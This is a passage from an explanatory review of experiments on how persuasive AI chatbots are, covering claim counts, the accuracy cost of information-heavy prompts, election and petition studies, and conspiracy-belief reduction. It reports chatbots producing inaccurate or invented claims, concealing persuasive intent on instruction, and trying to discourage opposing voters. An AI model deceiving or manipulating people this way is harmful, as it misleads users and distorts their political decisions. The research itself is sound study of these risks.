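The persuasion gained per claim also varied a lot around the figure of 0.30. In the third experiment, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt and 2.8 points more persuasion, or 0.16 points per claim. In the second conversation of the first experiment, it produced only 6.4 more claims but 2.7 points more persuasion, or 0.41 per claim. Diminishing returns could explain the difference and would fit the logarithmic line in the contest with human experts, but the two comparisons also used different models.

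The kind of claim seems to matter too. In the third experiment, the norms, debate and mega prompts all produced 12 or 13 claims per conversation. The debate and mega prompts were more persuasive than the basic prompt, but the norms prompt was less persuasive, even though it produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt. Many of its claims were presumably about how many people support a policy, which is a weaker reason to support it than evidence that it works.

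The reward model is an even clearer exception. With it, the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better-chosen claims or better wording.

A broader analysis covered every combination of model, training, prompt and personal information. The researchers used machine learning to predict the number of claims in each combination, then tested how well that number predicted opinions. They compared the result with the best prediction they could make from the combinations themselves. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% when they included only the commercial models.

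These percentages describe average effects rather than individual people, and among the full range of models more than half of the variation remains unexplained.

Hackenburg and colleagues call supplying information a key mechanism of persuasion. Because they assigned the prompts at random, the experiment shows that the prompts changed both opinions and the number of claims, but not that the claims changed the opinions. The same prompt could also have made replies longer or more confident, which could produce the same correlation between claims and opinion change.

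The researchers repeated the analysis using participants' ratings of how far they agreed that they had learned a lot. These ratings correlated with persuasion even more strongly than the claim counts did, at 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00), so GPT-4o miscounting claims is unlikely to explain the result. The ratings don't rule out an effect of length, because people may feel that they have learned more from a longer text.

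The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, education, party and other details. This increased persuasion by only 0.4 percentage points on average and never by more than one point. The result is some evidence against the idea that making many claims works mainly by raising the chance that one of them suits the reader, because a chatbot that knows its reader should then do much better. But perhaps the models couldn't work out which claim would suit whom.

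### How accuracy changed

The automated checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but accuracy varied widely between models and prompts, as the third experiment shows. The figures in the table combine conversations with and without the reward model.

| Model and prompt | Claims per conversation | Accuracy rate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), other prompts | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 pp |
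| GPT-4o (August 2024), information prompt | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 pp |
| GPT-4.5, other prompts | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 pp |
| GPT-4.5, information prompt | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 pp |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other prompts | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 pp |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), information prompt | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 pp |
| Grok-3, other prompts | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 pp |
| Grok-3, information prompt | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 pp |

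The information prompt made every model more persuasive and less accurate. The accuracy of the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%, and more than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate. Accuracy fell least in the older GPT-4o, which also added the fewest claims.

A plausible reason is that a model asked for many new and specific facts soon runs out of those it can recall reliably, then gives less reliable ones or invents them. The study did not test this directly.

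The combined effect of more claims and lower accuracy is clearest in the most persuasive set-ups. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the AI model, training, prompt and personal information. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for all conversations. Their average effect was 26.1 pp among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot.

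The 500 highly persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, or about 6.8 false claims per conversation. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. The reader of a highly persuasive conversation therefore saw more than seven times as many false claims and more than three times as many true ones, about 16 instead of 5.

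However, some changes raised persuasion without lowering accuracy:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training, open models | +1.8 pp | +5.0 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Reward model, Llama | +2.3 pp | −2.2 points |
| Reward model, commercial models in the third experiment | +0.8 pp | −0.3 points (not significant) |
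| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp | −12.5 points |
| Information prompt, GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.5 pp | −16.2 points |

Among the open models, which the researchers all trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. The smallest Qwen model had a persuasive effect of only 1.2 percentage points, and just 40% of its claims were accurate. A model has to be fairly capable to argue well, and that capability also helps it get facts right.

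Hackenburg and colleagues write that the methods that increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy". The information prompt did this, as did the reward model when applied to Llama, but the reward model made the commercial models slightly more persuasive with no clear loss of accuracy. Making models more persuasive often makes them less accurate, but these data don't show that this is unavoidable.

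### Are false claims a cause or a by-product?

The most persuasive chatbots were often inaccurate, and there are two possible explanations. False claims might persuade better than true ones, perhaps because a model can make invented evidence more striking than real evidence. Or false claims might be a by-product of making many claims, and persuade no better than true ones.

The researchers tested this by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this lowered its accuracy rate by 2.5 percentage points and its persuasive effect by 0.7 points (interval −1.7 to 0.3). The fabricating chatbot was no more persuasive, which favours the by-product explanation.

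But this is a weak test because the instruction barely changed what the model did. Under the information prompt, chatbots in that experiment made about nine claims per conversation. If the Llama model was typical, a fall of 2.5 percentage points means about one more false claim in every four or five conversations. Even if each false claim had a large effect, so few could hardly change the average. A convincing test would need a model that fabricated most of its evidence when told to.

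The researchers also looked at all the conditions together. They fitted a regression that predicts opinion change from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. For the third experiment, it gave:

predicted change = constant + 0.31 × (all claims) − 0.30 × (inaccurate claims)

An accurate claim counts only in the first term, so it is associated with a gain of 0.31 points. An inaccurate claim counts in both terms, so it is associated with a gain of 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01 points. Taken literally, these estimates imply that accurate claims persuaded people and inaccurate ones had almost no effect.

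According to the regression, the number of accurate claims alone would predict persuasion in the third experiment about as well as the accurate and total numbers together. In the contest with human experts, by contrast, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Comparing Grok-3 with GPT-4.5 helps explain the result. Under the information prompt, Grok-3 made about 16 accurate claims per conversation, roughly as many as GPT-4.5. But it also made about 19 inaccurate claims, compared with 6 for GPT-4.5, and was almost four points less persuasive. The false claims may not have helped it persuade people, or it may have been worse at arguing in other ways.

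Such comparisons can be misleading. In the opening conversations of the first experiment, the same regression implied that each false claim reduced persuasion by more than two points. Most readers don't notice a false claim, so it could hardly have that large an effect. More likely, the smallest models both made many false claims and argued badly.

The coefficient for inaccurate claims was negative in all four rounds of conversations, but statistically significant only in the opening round and the third experiment. These results give no evidence that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. It is unclear whether they are less persuasive, because the researchers never randomly assigned true or false claims while keeping everything else the same.

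GPT-4.5 allows a more even comparison because the researchers tested it on the same issues in the second and third experiments. Under the information prompt, it made 21 claims per conversation in the second experiment and 22 in the third, while its accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. Its persuasive effect was 14.7 pp in the second experiment and 15.5 pp in the third, a difference easily explained by chance. The reason for the higher accuracy is unclear and may lie in the fact-checking rather than the model. If the improvement was real, GPT-4.5 made about a third fewer false claims without becoming less persuasive.

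### The same prompt on a newer model

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a July 2026 experiment on disclosure that used the same information prompt with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 study. The prompt may explain at least as much of the increase as the newer model does.

The figure of 0.70 is an average over all eight prompts and all the models, including the smallest. Conversations in the 2025 study contained about seven chatbot messages, so under the information prompt the older GPT-4o made roughly 1.5 claims per message, GPT-4.5 about 3 and the newer GPT-4o almost 4. GPT-5.6 Terra's 2.01 falls within that range, so the comparison does not show that models now make more claims when given the same instructions.

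Accuracy changed much more. The same checking procedure counted 95.7% of the newer model's claims as accurate, against 62% for GPT-4o in 2025. Of the 545 claims not counted as accurate, 284 scored exactly 50, just short of the cut-off. Part of the improvement could come from changes in what the checker found online, since the two checks were more than a year apart.

The accurate chatbot still appears to have been persuasive. Among people who received no disclosure, average support rose by 12.6 points during the conversation. This figure overstates its persuasiveness compared with the 2025 results, because the study had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation and the researchers purposely picked issues on which earlier chatbots had done well. False claims cannot have contributed much to the change, because the chatbot made only about one inaccurate claim in every three conversations,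 compared with almost seven per conversation for the most persuasive set-ups of 2025.

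## Candidates, petitions and campaign advertisements

An opinion about the state pension age is probably easier to change than a preference between two presidential candidates, and stating it commits a person to nothing. Three studies tested whether factual claims persuade people when the decision matters more. In Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for a candidate lost more than half their influence when they had to avoid facts. In an American study that compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, the instruction to use facts seemed to help some models but made others less persuasive. When researchers asked people to sign a real petition, that instruction was the least effective of eight strategies.

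### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted before the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of them then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them, the other half chose the personal quality they considered most important in a candidate, and all of them explained their choice. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. The chatbot could search the web and was instructed to be respectful and "fact-based".

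Every participant talked to a chatbot meant to persuade them, so there was no control group. The results are differences between people who talked to opposing chatbots, which makes the effects look larger than those in the British studies. If two opposing chatbots are equally persuasive, each accounts for about half of the difference.

In the United States, the gap was 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7), with about 3.8 points for conversations about policy and 1.9 for those about personal qualities. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada, where 1,530 people heard arguments for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 in Poland, where 2,118 people heard arguments for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Even these larger gaps amount to only about five points per chatbot, roughly half the effect of an average conversation about British policy.

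People also changed how they said they would vote. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding difference was 8.4 points for Carney and 9.5 for Trzaskowski. About a third of the change in preference remained when the researchers contacted the American participants again, an average of 41 days later.

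A fourth experiment, with 501 people, concerned a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among participants without extreme views, support differed by 22.7 points between those who talked to the chatbot in favour and those who talked to the one against. Strong opponents who talked to the chatbot in favour ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those whose chatbot had argued that cats are better than dogs.

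In their replies to the journal's referees, published with the referee reports as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that more facts made little difference. This would explain why the effect was largest for the obscure ballot measure. But they did not test the explanation, and the American experiment differed from those in Canada and Poland in other ways. For example, half of its conversations were about personal qualities, while the Canadian and Polish ones were all about policy.

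### Taking the facts away

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues prompted some chatbots to keep their arguments general, avoid specific facts and use analogies and metaphors. One resulting message compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a gardener tending the economy. In Poland, the researchers also tested a prompt that banned personalisation and another that gave no advice on how to persuade.

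| Country and prompt | Gap between opposing chatbots | Difference from the ordinary prompt (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, ordinary | 10.0 points | – |
| Canada, no facts | 4.2 points | −5.9 (−9.3 to −2.5) |
| Poland, ordinary | 9.9 points | – |
| Poland, no personalisation | 8.4 points | −1.6 (−6.0 to 2.9) |
| Poland, no advice | 8.1 points | −1.8 (−6.3 to 2.7) |
| Poland, no facts | 2.2 points | −7.7 (−11.8 to −3.7) |

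The chatbots persuaded far less when told not to use facts, and the gap shrank by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, this is stronger evidence that facts help persuade than a correlation between claims and persuasion would be. Length is also a less likely explanation here than in the contest with debaters. The researchers requested a succinct message in both the ordinary and the no-facts prompts, and the published examples of each are about 200 words long. A few examples can't establish the average length, but they suggest that the chatbots wrote nearly as much without facts.

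Besides banning facts, the prompt told the models not to use "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking". One referee called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing", but accepted the study after Lin and colleagues added examples of what the chatbots had written. But in ratings by two models, the chatbots without facts also did less to answer objections in advance or to make people think. Chen and colleagues raise the related concern that forbidding a model to use facts may make it perform worse in general.

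The Polish results partly answer this concern. The ban on personalisation was just as emphatic. The chatbot could briefly acknowledge each message but not tailor its arguments to the participant, yet the gap fell by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. An awkward restriction is therefore not enough to make a chatbot unpersuasive. But the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbots became less persuasive because they lost their facts or because they lost the reasoning that connected those facts to a conclusion.

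The chatbots were most persuasive with people who initially preferred the other candidate. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence against theories of politically motivated reasoning, which predict that people will dismiss facts that challenge their side. The facts clearly swayed some opponents, but the comparison with supporters is less informative because many supporters had already given their candidate the highest possible rating.

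### Accuracy and the candidate's party

Lin and colleagues used a Perplexity model with web search to score the accuracy of the chatbots' messages from 0 to 100. In the United States, pro-Trump messages scored 22.5 points lower on average than pro-Harris messages. The difference shrank from about 35 points in the first message to under 10 in the last, mainly because the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate as the conversation went on.

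To check whether the pattern was limited to one model, the researchers had 12 others write opening replies to 400 of the participants. All 12 were less accurate when they argued for Trump, by 49 points on average. Messages for right-leaning candidates were also less accurate in the other two countries, but the gap was much smaller, at about 6 points in Poland and 2 in Canada with the ordinary prompt. The two sides of the psychedelics debate did not differ significantly in accuracy.

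Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai refereed the study and wrote a commentary on it. Nature Asia (2025) quotes their conclusion that persuasion by AI can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when the models are told to be truthful. If a model's training text contained fewer accurate arguments for one candidate, or more false ones, the model would probably reproduce that imbalance.

This is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary what the models had learned, and the candidates' records could also have produced the difference. A chatbot that must defend its candidate's weak record on an issue has few true things to say. A message suggesting that Trump might take a more nuanced approach to climate policy in future scored 20 because his past actions suggested otherwise. Similarly, a message from the pro-Harris chatbot praising her consistency scored 25 because she had changed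 her position on several issues.

The scores also don't distinguish false statements from one-sided ones, which can mislead people by leaving out context even when they contain no invented facts. A message that credited Trump's tax reforms with substantial economic growth scored 25, partly because it ignored trends that had begun under Barack Obama.

The checker could also be politically biased, so Lin and colleagues tested it in two ways. Its ratings of 207 news articles correlated at 0.79 with the average ratings of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. They also showed 80 of its verdicts to 801 Democrats and Republicans, and the group, on average, agreed with each one.

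Both tests have limits. Results from news articles may not apply to chatbot messages, and people who see a verdict with its explanation may simply accept it. The group's agreement was also mild, at 4.4 on a six-point scale. Even so, bias is unlikely to explain the whole American difference. It is much less certain that models are generally less accurate when they argue for the right, because the study covered only three right-leaning candidates and the difference in Canada was tiny.

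The extra inaccuracy did not make the chatbots more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot was, if anything, slightly less persuasive than the pro-Harris one, and conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about personal qualities. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth." These comparisons don't directly test the effect of inaccuracy, because the candidates and topics also differed, but they are consistent with the idea that false claims are a by-product of making many claims.

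In Canada, the chatbots' messages scored about five points lower for accuracy when the chatbots were barred from using specific facts.

### Against campaign advertisements

In two American experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen and colleagues compared seven models with videos that campaigns already use. They measured how many more people took the persuader's side than in a control group that saw nothing political.

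The chatbots increased support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds increased it by 13.5. The chatbots' effect on the minimum wage issue was 13.6 points, but the video advertisement for that issue failed to load. The researchers substituted the effect from their own earlier study, which was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they reweighted it to match the new participants. The tuition comparison is therefore more reliable.

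The chatbots also had more time. They wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, while a speaker at an ordinary pace would fit about 75 to 150 words into a video of that length. The experiment shows that a conversation can persuade people more than a short advertisement, but the chatbot's words may not have been any better.

In their second experiment, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues used newer models, which always argued against the participant's view. The models again received either the information prompt or a plain instruction to persuade.

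| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp | +2.9 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp | +3.3 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp | −2.3 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp | −9.4 pp |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The estimates have standard errors of about two to five points, so the smaller differences for the other three models could be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to attribute to chance because the older GPT-4.1 had also been less persuasive with the information prompt.

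This result differs from those in Canada and Poland, perhaps because Lin and colleagues took away facts that chatbots would normally use, while Chen and colleagues told chatbots to use more. The Polish chatbots that received no advice on how to persuade used about as many facts as those told to be fact-based. If the first few facts account for most of the persuasive effect, removing them all would make a chatbot much less persuasive, and adding more would help only a little.

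But diminishing returns can't explain why GPT-5 lost nine points, so the information prompt must have displaced something that was persuading people. To find out what, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations on ten strategies, each from 1 to 5. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 stood out for urging people to act, for instance by calling their state representative. Across all the conversations, each extra point for such calls to action was associated with 0.38 points more opinion change on a five-point scale, compared with only 0.01 for each extra point for sources, evidence and numbers.

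These figures can be misleading, as Chen and colleagues point out. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative only after the participant has started to agree, which would make the call to action a result of persuasion. The evidence rating measures how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made, so it isn't directly comparable with the claim counts in the British studies.

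Facts still seem to contribute a good deal to how persuasive chatbots are, at least on average. But a campaign that used the British study's best prompt with GPT-5 would probably have made its chatbot less persuasive.

### From opinions to signatures

People may change their opinions a lot without acting on them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could enter their name and email address on the petition's website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

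In the first of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than a control group that had discussed a neutral topic. They also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. In the second experiment, which tested strategies designed to prompt action, the effect on signing was 19.7 points.

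The information prompt again changed opinions more than the alternatives. In the first experiment, it increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive prompts chosen at random. But it increased signing by 12 points, slightly less than the 13 points for the other prompts.

The second experiment tested eight strategies on about 1,000 people each. The most effective was a combined prompt that let the model choose among all the others, which increased signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act came next, at 21.2 points, followed by leading them through increasingly specific commitments, at 20.6. Supplying facts about the issue was the least effective, at 16.2.

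The weakest strategy for getting signatures still had about two thirds of the effect of the strongest, 16.2 points compared with 23.7. People still signed when the chatbot used facts, but facts didn't have the advantage over other strategies that they had in changing opinions. The choice of strategy mattered much less for signatures than for support, where the effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

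Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on support and its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are very imprecise because they are based on so few points. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the second runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

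The participants' own reports are more informative. Support for the petition increased more where they said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing the petition were slightly negative and could easily be zero.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing persuasion, which changes the minds of people who disagree, from mobilisation, which gets existing supporters to act. In an exploratory analysis, they found the chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who already supported it.

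Suppose two people rate their support for better treatment of pigs from 1 to 7. One starts at 2, learns several new facts and moves to 4, a large change but not enough to make her sign a petition. The other starts at 6, needs no convincing, and signs because somebody asks him to do it now. A strategy that works well on people like her will change opinions a lot but produce few signatures.

The American election experiment shows a similar split. The chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among the opposing candidate's supporters, but they increased people's stated likelihood of voting only among those who already favoured the chatbot's candidate. The chatbots also tried to discourage opponents from voting, with no significant effect.

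Some kinds of factual claims may be effective at prompting action. In the later donation contest with canvassers, the successful chatbot gave facts about what a donation would achieve. Someone who already cares about a cause may find that information more useful than further evidence that the problem exists.

Signing a petition is also a small act, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

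### Will people read the messages?

Participants in all three studies were paid to take part, as they were in the contest with debaters. Outside a study, the people who most need persuading have the least reason to start talking to the other side's chatbot. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that getting opponents to engage would be a major challenge for a campaign. They add that people who choose to join studies involving AI may be easier for a chatbot to persuade than others.

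A campaign's chatbot might also be less persuasive than those in the experiments, because voters would probably be more guarded with one that carried a party's logo. Nature Asia reports that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the instructions in the American experiment described it as neutral and non-judgemental. Hackenburg and colleagues told their chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

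On college tuition, the chatbots were 1.5 times as effective as the video, so a video that reached more than 1.5 times as many people would change more minds overall. On the minimum wage, a video would need to reach about 2.3 times as many, though that comparison is less reliable. An advertisement shown before a programme people already want to watch could easily reach that many, but viewers at home may pay it less attention than the paid participants did.

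The concern is that some persuaders won't have to attract an audience. Chen and colleagues note that people increasingly rely on AI systems for political information and advice on elections. Somebody who gained control of such a system could influence people who came to it with their own questions and trusted its answers. Chen and colleagues also warn that AI could flood social media with persuasive content, though their experiments tested only conversations.

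A more ordinary route is to mobilise supporters. A campaign already has many of their email addresses, and they are more likely than opponents to accept an invitation to chat. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the group of greatest concern is people who agree but have not yet acted. Long factual messages seem to have the least advantage over other approaches with this group. Facts work best on opponents, who will be much harder to reach.

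One referee of the election study questioned whether the prospect was so alarming. The chatbots had been polite and fairly accurate, the referee wrote, and voters also get information from cable news, social media and ill-informed relatives. A chatbot could give inattentive citizens accurate information cheaply, but it could also spread falsehoods. Lin and colleagues then replaced the word "threat" in their paper with more neutral terms.

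A campaign could measure the effect of reach directly by inviting a random half of its contacts to talk to a chatbot and later surveying everyone, including those who ignored the invitation. If one person in fifty accepted and the chatbot moved that group by 20 points, the average effect among everyone invited would be 0.4 points. None of the three studies measured persuasion this way.

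## Conspiracy conversations with the facts, the length or the dialogue removed

Chatbots in Canada and Poland lost most of their influence without facts, and those in the contest with debaters lost part of theirs when they had to write briefly and slowly. Neither experiment shows what happens when a chatbot keeps its facts but uses fewer words. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,193 people who believed in conspiracy theories. They removed one ingredient at a time from a chatbot that argued against those beliefs. Halving the length of its messages did not detectably weaken its effect, but removing facts and reasoning reduced the effect by about two thirds.

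### How the conversations worked

American adults recruited online described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. Many chose the Kennedy assassination, hidden evidence of aliens or the idea that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. A model condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating of at least 50, and the average rating was about 81.

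The chatbot received the participant's rating and written reasons, so it could respond to that person's evidence starting with its first message. It wrote three messages, and then the participant rated the same sentence again. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. The second had 903 and used the much newer GPT-5.2.

The first experiment had no control group, so its results are falls in belief from before the conversation to after it, which are not quite the same as the persuasive effects in the British studies. In the second experiment, a control group talked to the chatbot about firefighters, American medicine, or cats and dogs. Their belief fell by only 1.4 points, which suggests that little of the fall in the first experiment would have happened anyway.

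### Fewer words or no facts

Four conditions of the first experiment bear most directly on length and facts:

| Condition | Instruction to the model | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words | Fall in belief (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Persuade | 1,226 | 26.5 | 2.2 | 10.9 points (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Concise | Persuade as briefly as possible | 588 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 13.8 points (9.6 to 18.1) |
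| Just the facts | Inform rather than persuade | 1,340 | 33.4 | 2.5 | 11.6 points (7.9 to 15.3) |
| No facts | Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 829 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 3.8 points (1.4 to 6.3) |

The chatbot supplied many facts even though the baseline prompt did not ask for them. When the researchers told it to be brief, it wrote 52% fewer words and made a third fewer claims. Belief fell slightly further than in the baseline condition, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

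The chatbot without facts wrote about 40% more words than the concise one but reduced belief less than a third as much. Adding words does not by itself make a message more persuasive. This fits the 1985 experiment on environmental arguments, in which padding persuaded only students who knew little about the subject. People who can name and defend a conspiracy theory presumably know something about it.

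The researchers also told the chatbot not to use counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other persuasion based on reasons, so the loss could come from missing facts, missing reasoning or both. The same problem arises in the Canadian and Polish election experiments, whose researchers included Costello, Pennycook and Rand and whose prompt had overlapping wording.

The chatbot mostly followed its instructions, making fewer than one specific, checkable claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the baseline condition. It used stories and appeals to feelings instead. In one reply, it compared controlling the world in secret to organising a potluck dinner for thousands of guests. In another, it asked a participant to consider how hard it is to keep a secret among a few friends, which comes close to a reasoned argument. Some of the remaining 3.8 points may come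 from such lapses, and some from the small drift seen in the control group.

In the just-the-facts condition, the researchers prompted the chatbot for "accurate information about the state of the evidence" without mentioning persuasion, and belief still fell by 11.6 points. Asking for accuracy therefore did not make the chatbot noticeably less persuasive, although the researchers did not score the accuracy of its claims. Belief fell by 9.1 points among participants told beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 points among those told they were about to debate it.

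Each altered condition had only 127 to 164 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six or seven points, which is more than half the baseline effect. Although no difference was significant, the intervals are consistent with the just-the-facts chatbot losing up to a third of the baseline effect. For the concise chatbot, a loss of more than about a fifth is unlikely.

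### One message instead of a conversation

In the second experiment, some participants read a single message tailored to their reasons for believing and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for people who had the full conversation. Relative to the control group, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%. Single messages about British policy had produced about two thirds of the effect of conversations.

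Of the people assigned to the conversation, 5.1% dropped out, compared with 0.8% of those given the message to read. If every dropout had kept their original belief, the conversation's effect would have been 12.5 points and the message's 10.3, so dropouts do not explain the result.

Replacing the full conversation with a single message also cut the average number of claims from 44 to 19. Persuasion may therefore have fallen slightly because the message contained fewer claims, because participants couldn't raise objections, or both.

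Tailoring seems to matter more than the chance to reply. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a static list of known facts in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the chatbot reduced belief in participants' own theories by 7.0 and 7.5 points, and the list reduced it by only about one point each time.

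These lists could not be very informative because so little was known, and people may have skimmed them. Still, the facts were much less persuasive when they weren't chosen to address the reader's own reasons for believing.

The Trump experiment also shows that a chatbot can persuade people with few facts. Almost nothing was known about the gunman, so the chatbot relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked questions and encouraged people to rely on credible sources. Its effect was about half as large as GPT-5.2's effect on established theories. We would expect this if facts help, but the events and participants also differed.

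### What the more persuasive messages contained

Costello and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate how much the chatbot's first message in each conversation used each of 16 strategies, on a scale from none to high. They combined strategies that tended to occur together into five groups and scored each message on every group. For the four conditions in the table above, they estimated how belief change varied with each score, holding the condition, the initial belief and the other four scores constant.

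| Group of strategies | Extra fall in belief per standard deviation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Factual and reasoned rebuttal | 4.85 points (2.29 to 7.25) |
| Sources and experts | 3.24 points (1.39 to 5.20) |
| Rapport and common ground | −0.11 points (−2.19 to 1.86) |
| Harms and empathy | −0.83 points (−2.61 to 0.92) |
| Stories, metaphors and examples | −1.09 points (−2.85 to 0.78) |

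Readers' belief fell by almost five points more, on average, when a message scored one standard deviation higher for rebuttal than another message from the same condition with the same scores for everything else.

The finding on rapport has some experimental support. The concise and just-the-facts chatbots both scored more than a standard deviation lower on rapport than the baseline chatbot, but neither was detectably less persuasive. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on information.

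GPT-4o gave high rebuttal scores to messages that contradicted the participant's evidence, offered another explanation or exposed a flaw in the reasoning. A message could do this without containing many facts, and within each condition, messages with more claims scored slightly lower on rebuttal (a correlation of −0.14).

The number of facts was not related to belief change either. Across 1,963 conversations from both experiments, each additional specific factual claim was associated with a change of −0.003 points (interval −0.10 to 0.09). But in the British study of 19 models, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

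The two figures come from different comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared averages under randomly assigned prompts, because individual conversations differ for many other reasons. A stubborn believer who lists ten pieces of evidence may lead the chatbot to make more claims and still not change their mind, which would hide a real benefit of additional claims. But the randomly assigned conditions show no clear benefit either, since belief fell about as much with 18 claims as with 33.

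Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. That would fit the idea that making more claims helps mainly by raising the chance that one of them matters to the reader. A chatbot given the reader's reasons can find that claim sooner. The British study offers less support, because telling chatbots about the participant's reasons and background added less than half a point on average.

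The kind of claim may matter too. Belief fell further when a larger share of the claims were inferences, such as that faking the Moon landings would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. It fell less when a larger share were moral or political judgements. Both results are correlations, and although the researchers adjusted for the broad topic, theories on the same topic can still differ. For example, it is easier to argue that a Kennedy plot could not have stayed secret if it supposedly involved thousands of people rather than three, but believers in the larger plot may also be easier to persuade.

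### Sources and experts

The "sources and experts" score covered giving information from credible sources, stressing agreement among experts, and suggesting further reading. It was less strongly associated with belief change than rebuttal was, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This is a correlation between what the chatbot wrote and how much people's beliefs changed. No condition removed citations while leaving the facts in place. GPT-4o found credible sources in 80% of the baseline chatbot's first messages and 2% of the no-facts chatbot's, so the no-facts prompt removed both. The concise and just-the-facts chatbots used sources less than the baseline chatbot did, by about 0.3 standard deviations. At 3.24 points per standard deviation, that would reduce the change in belief by about one point, far too little for the experiment to detect.

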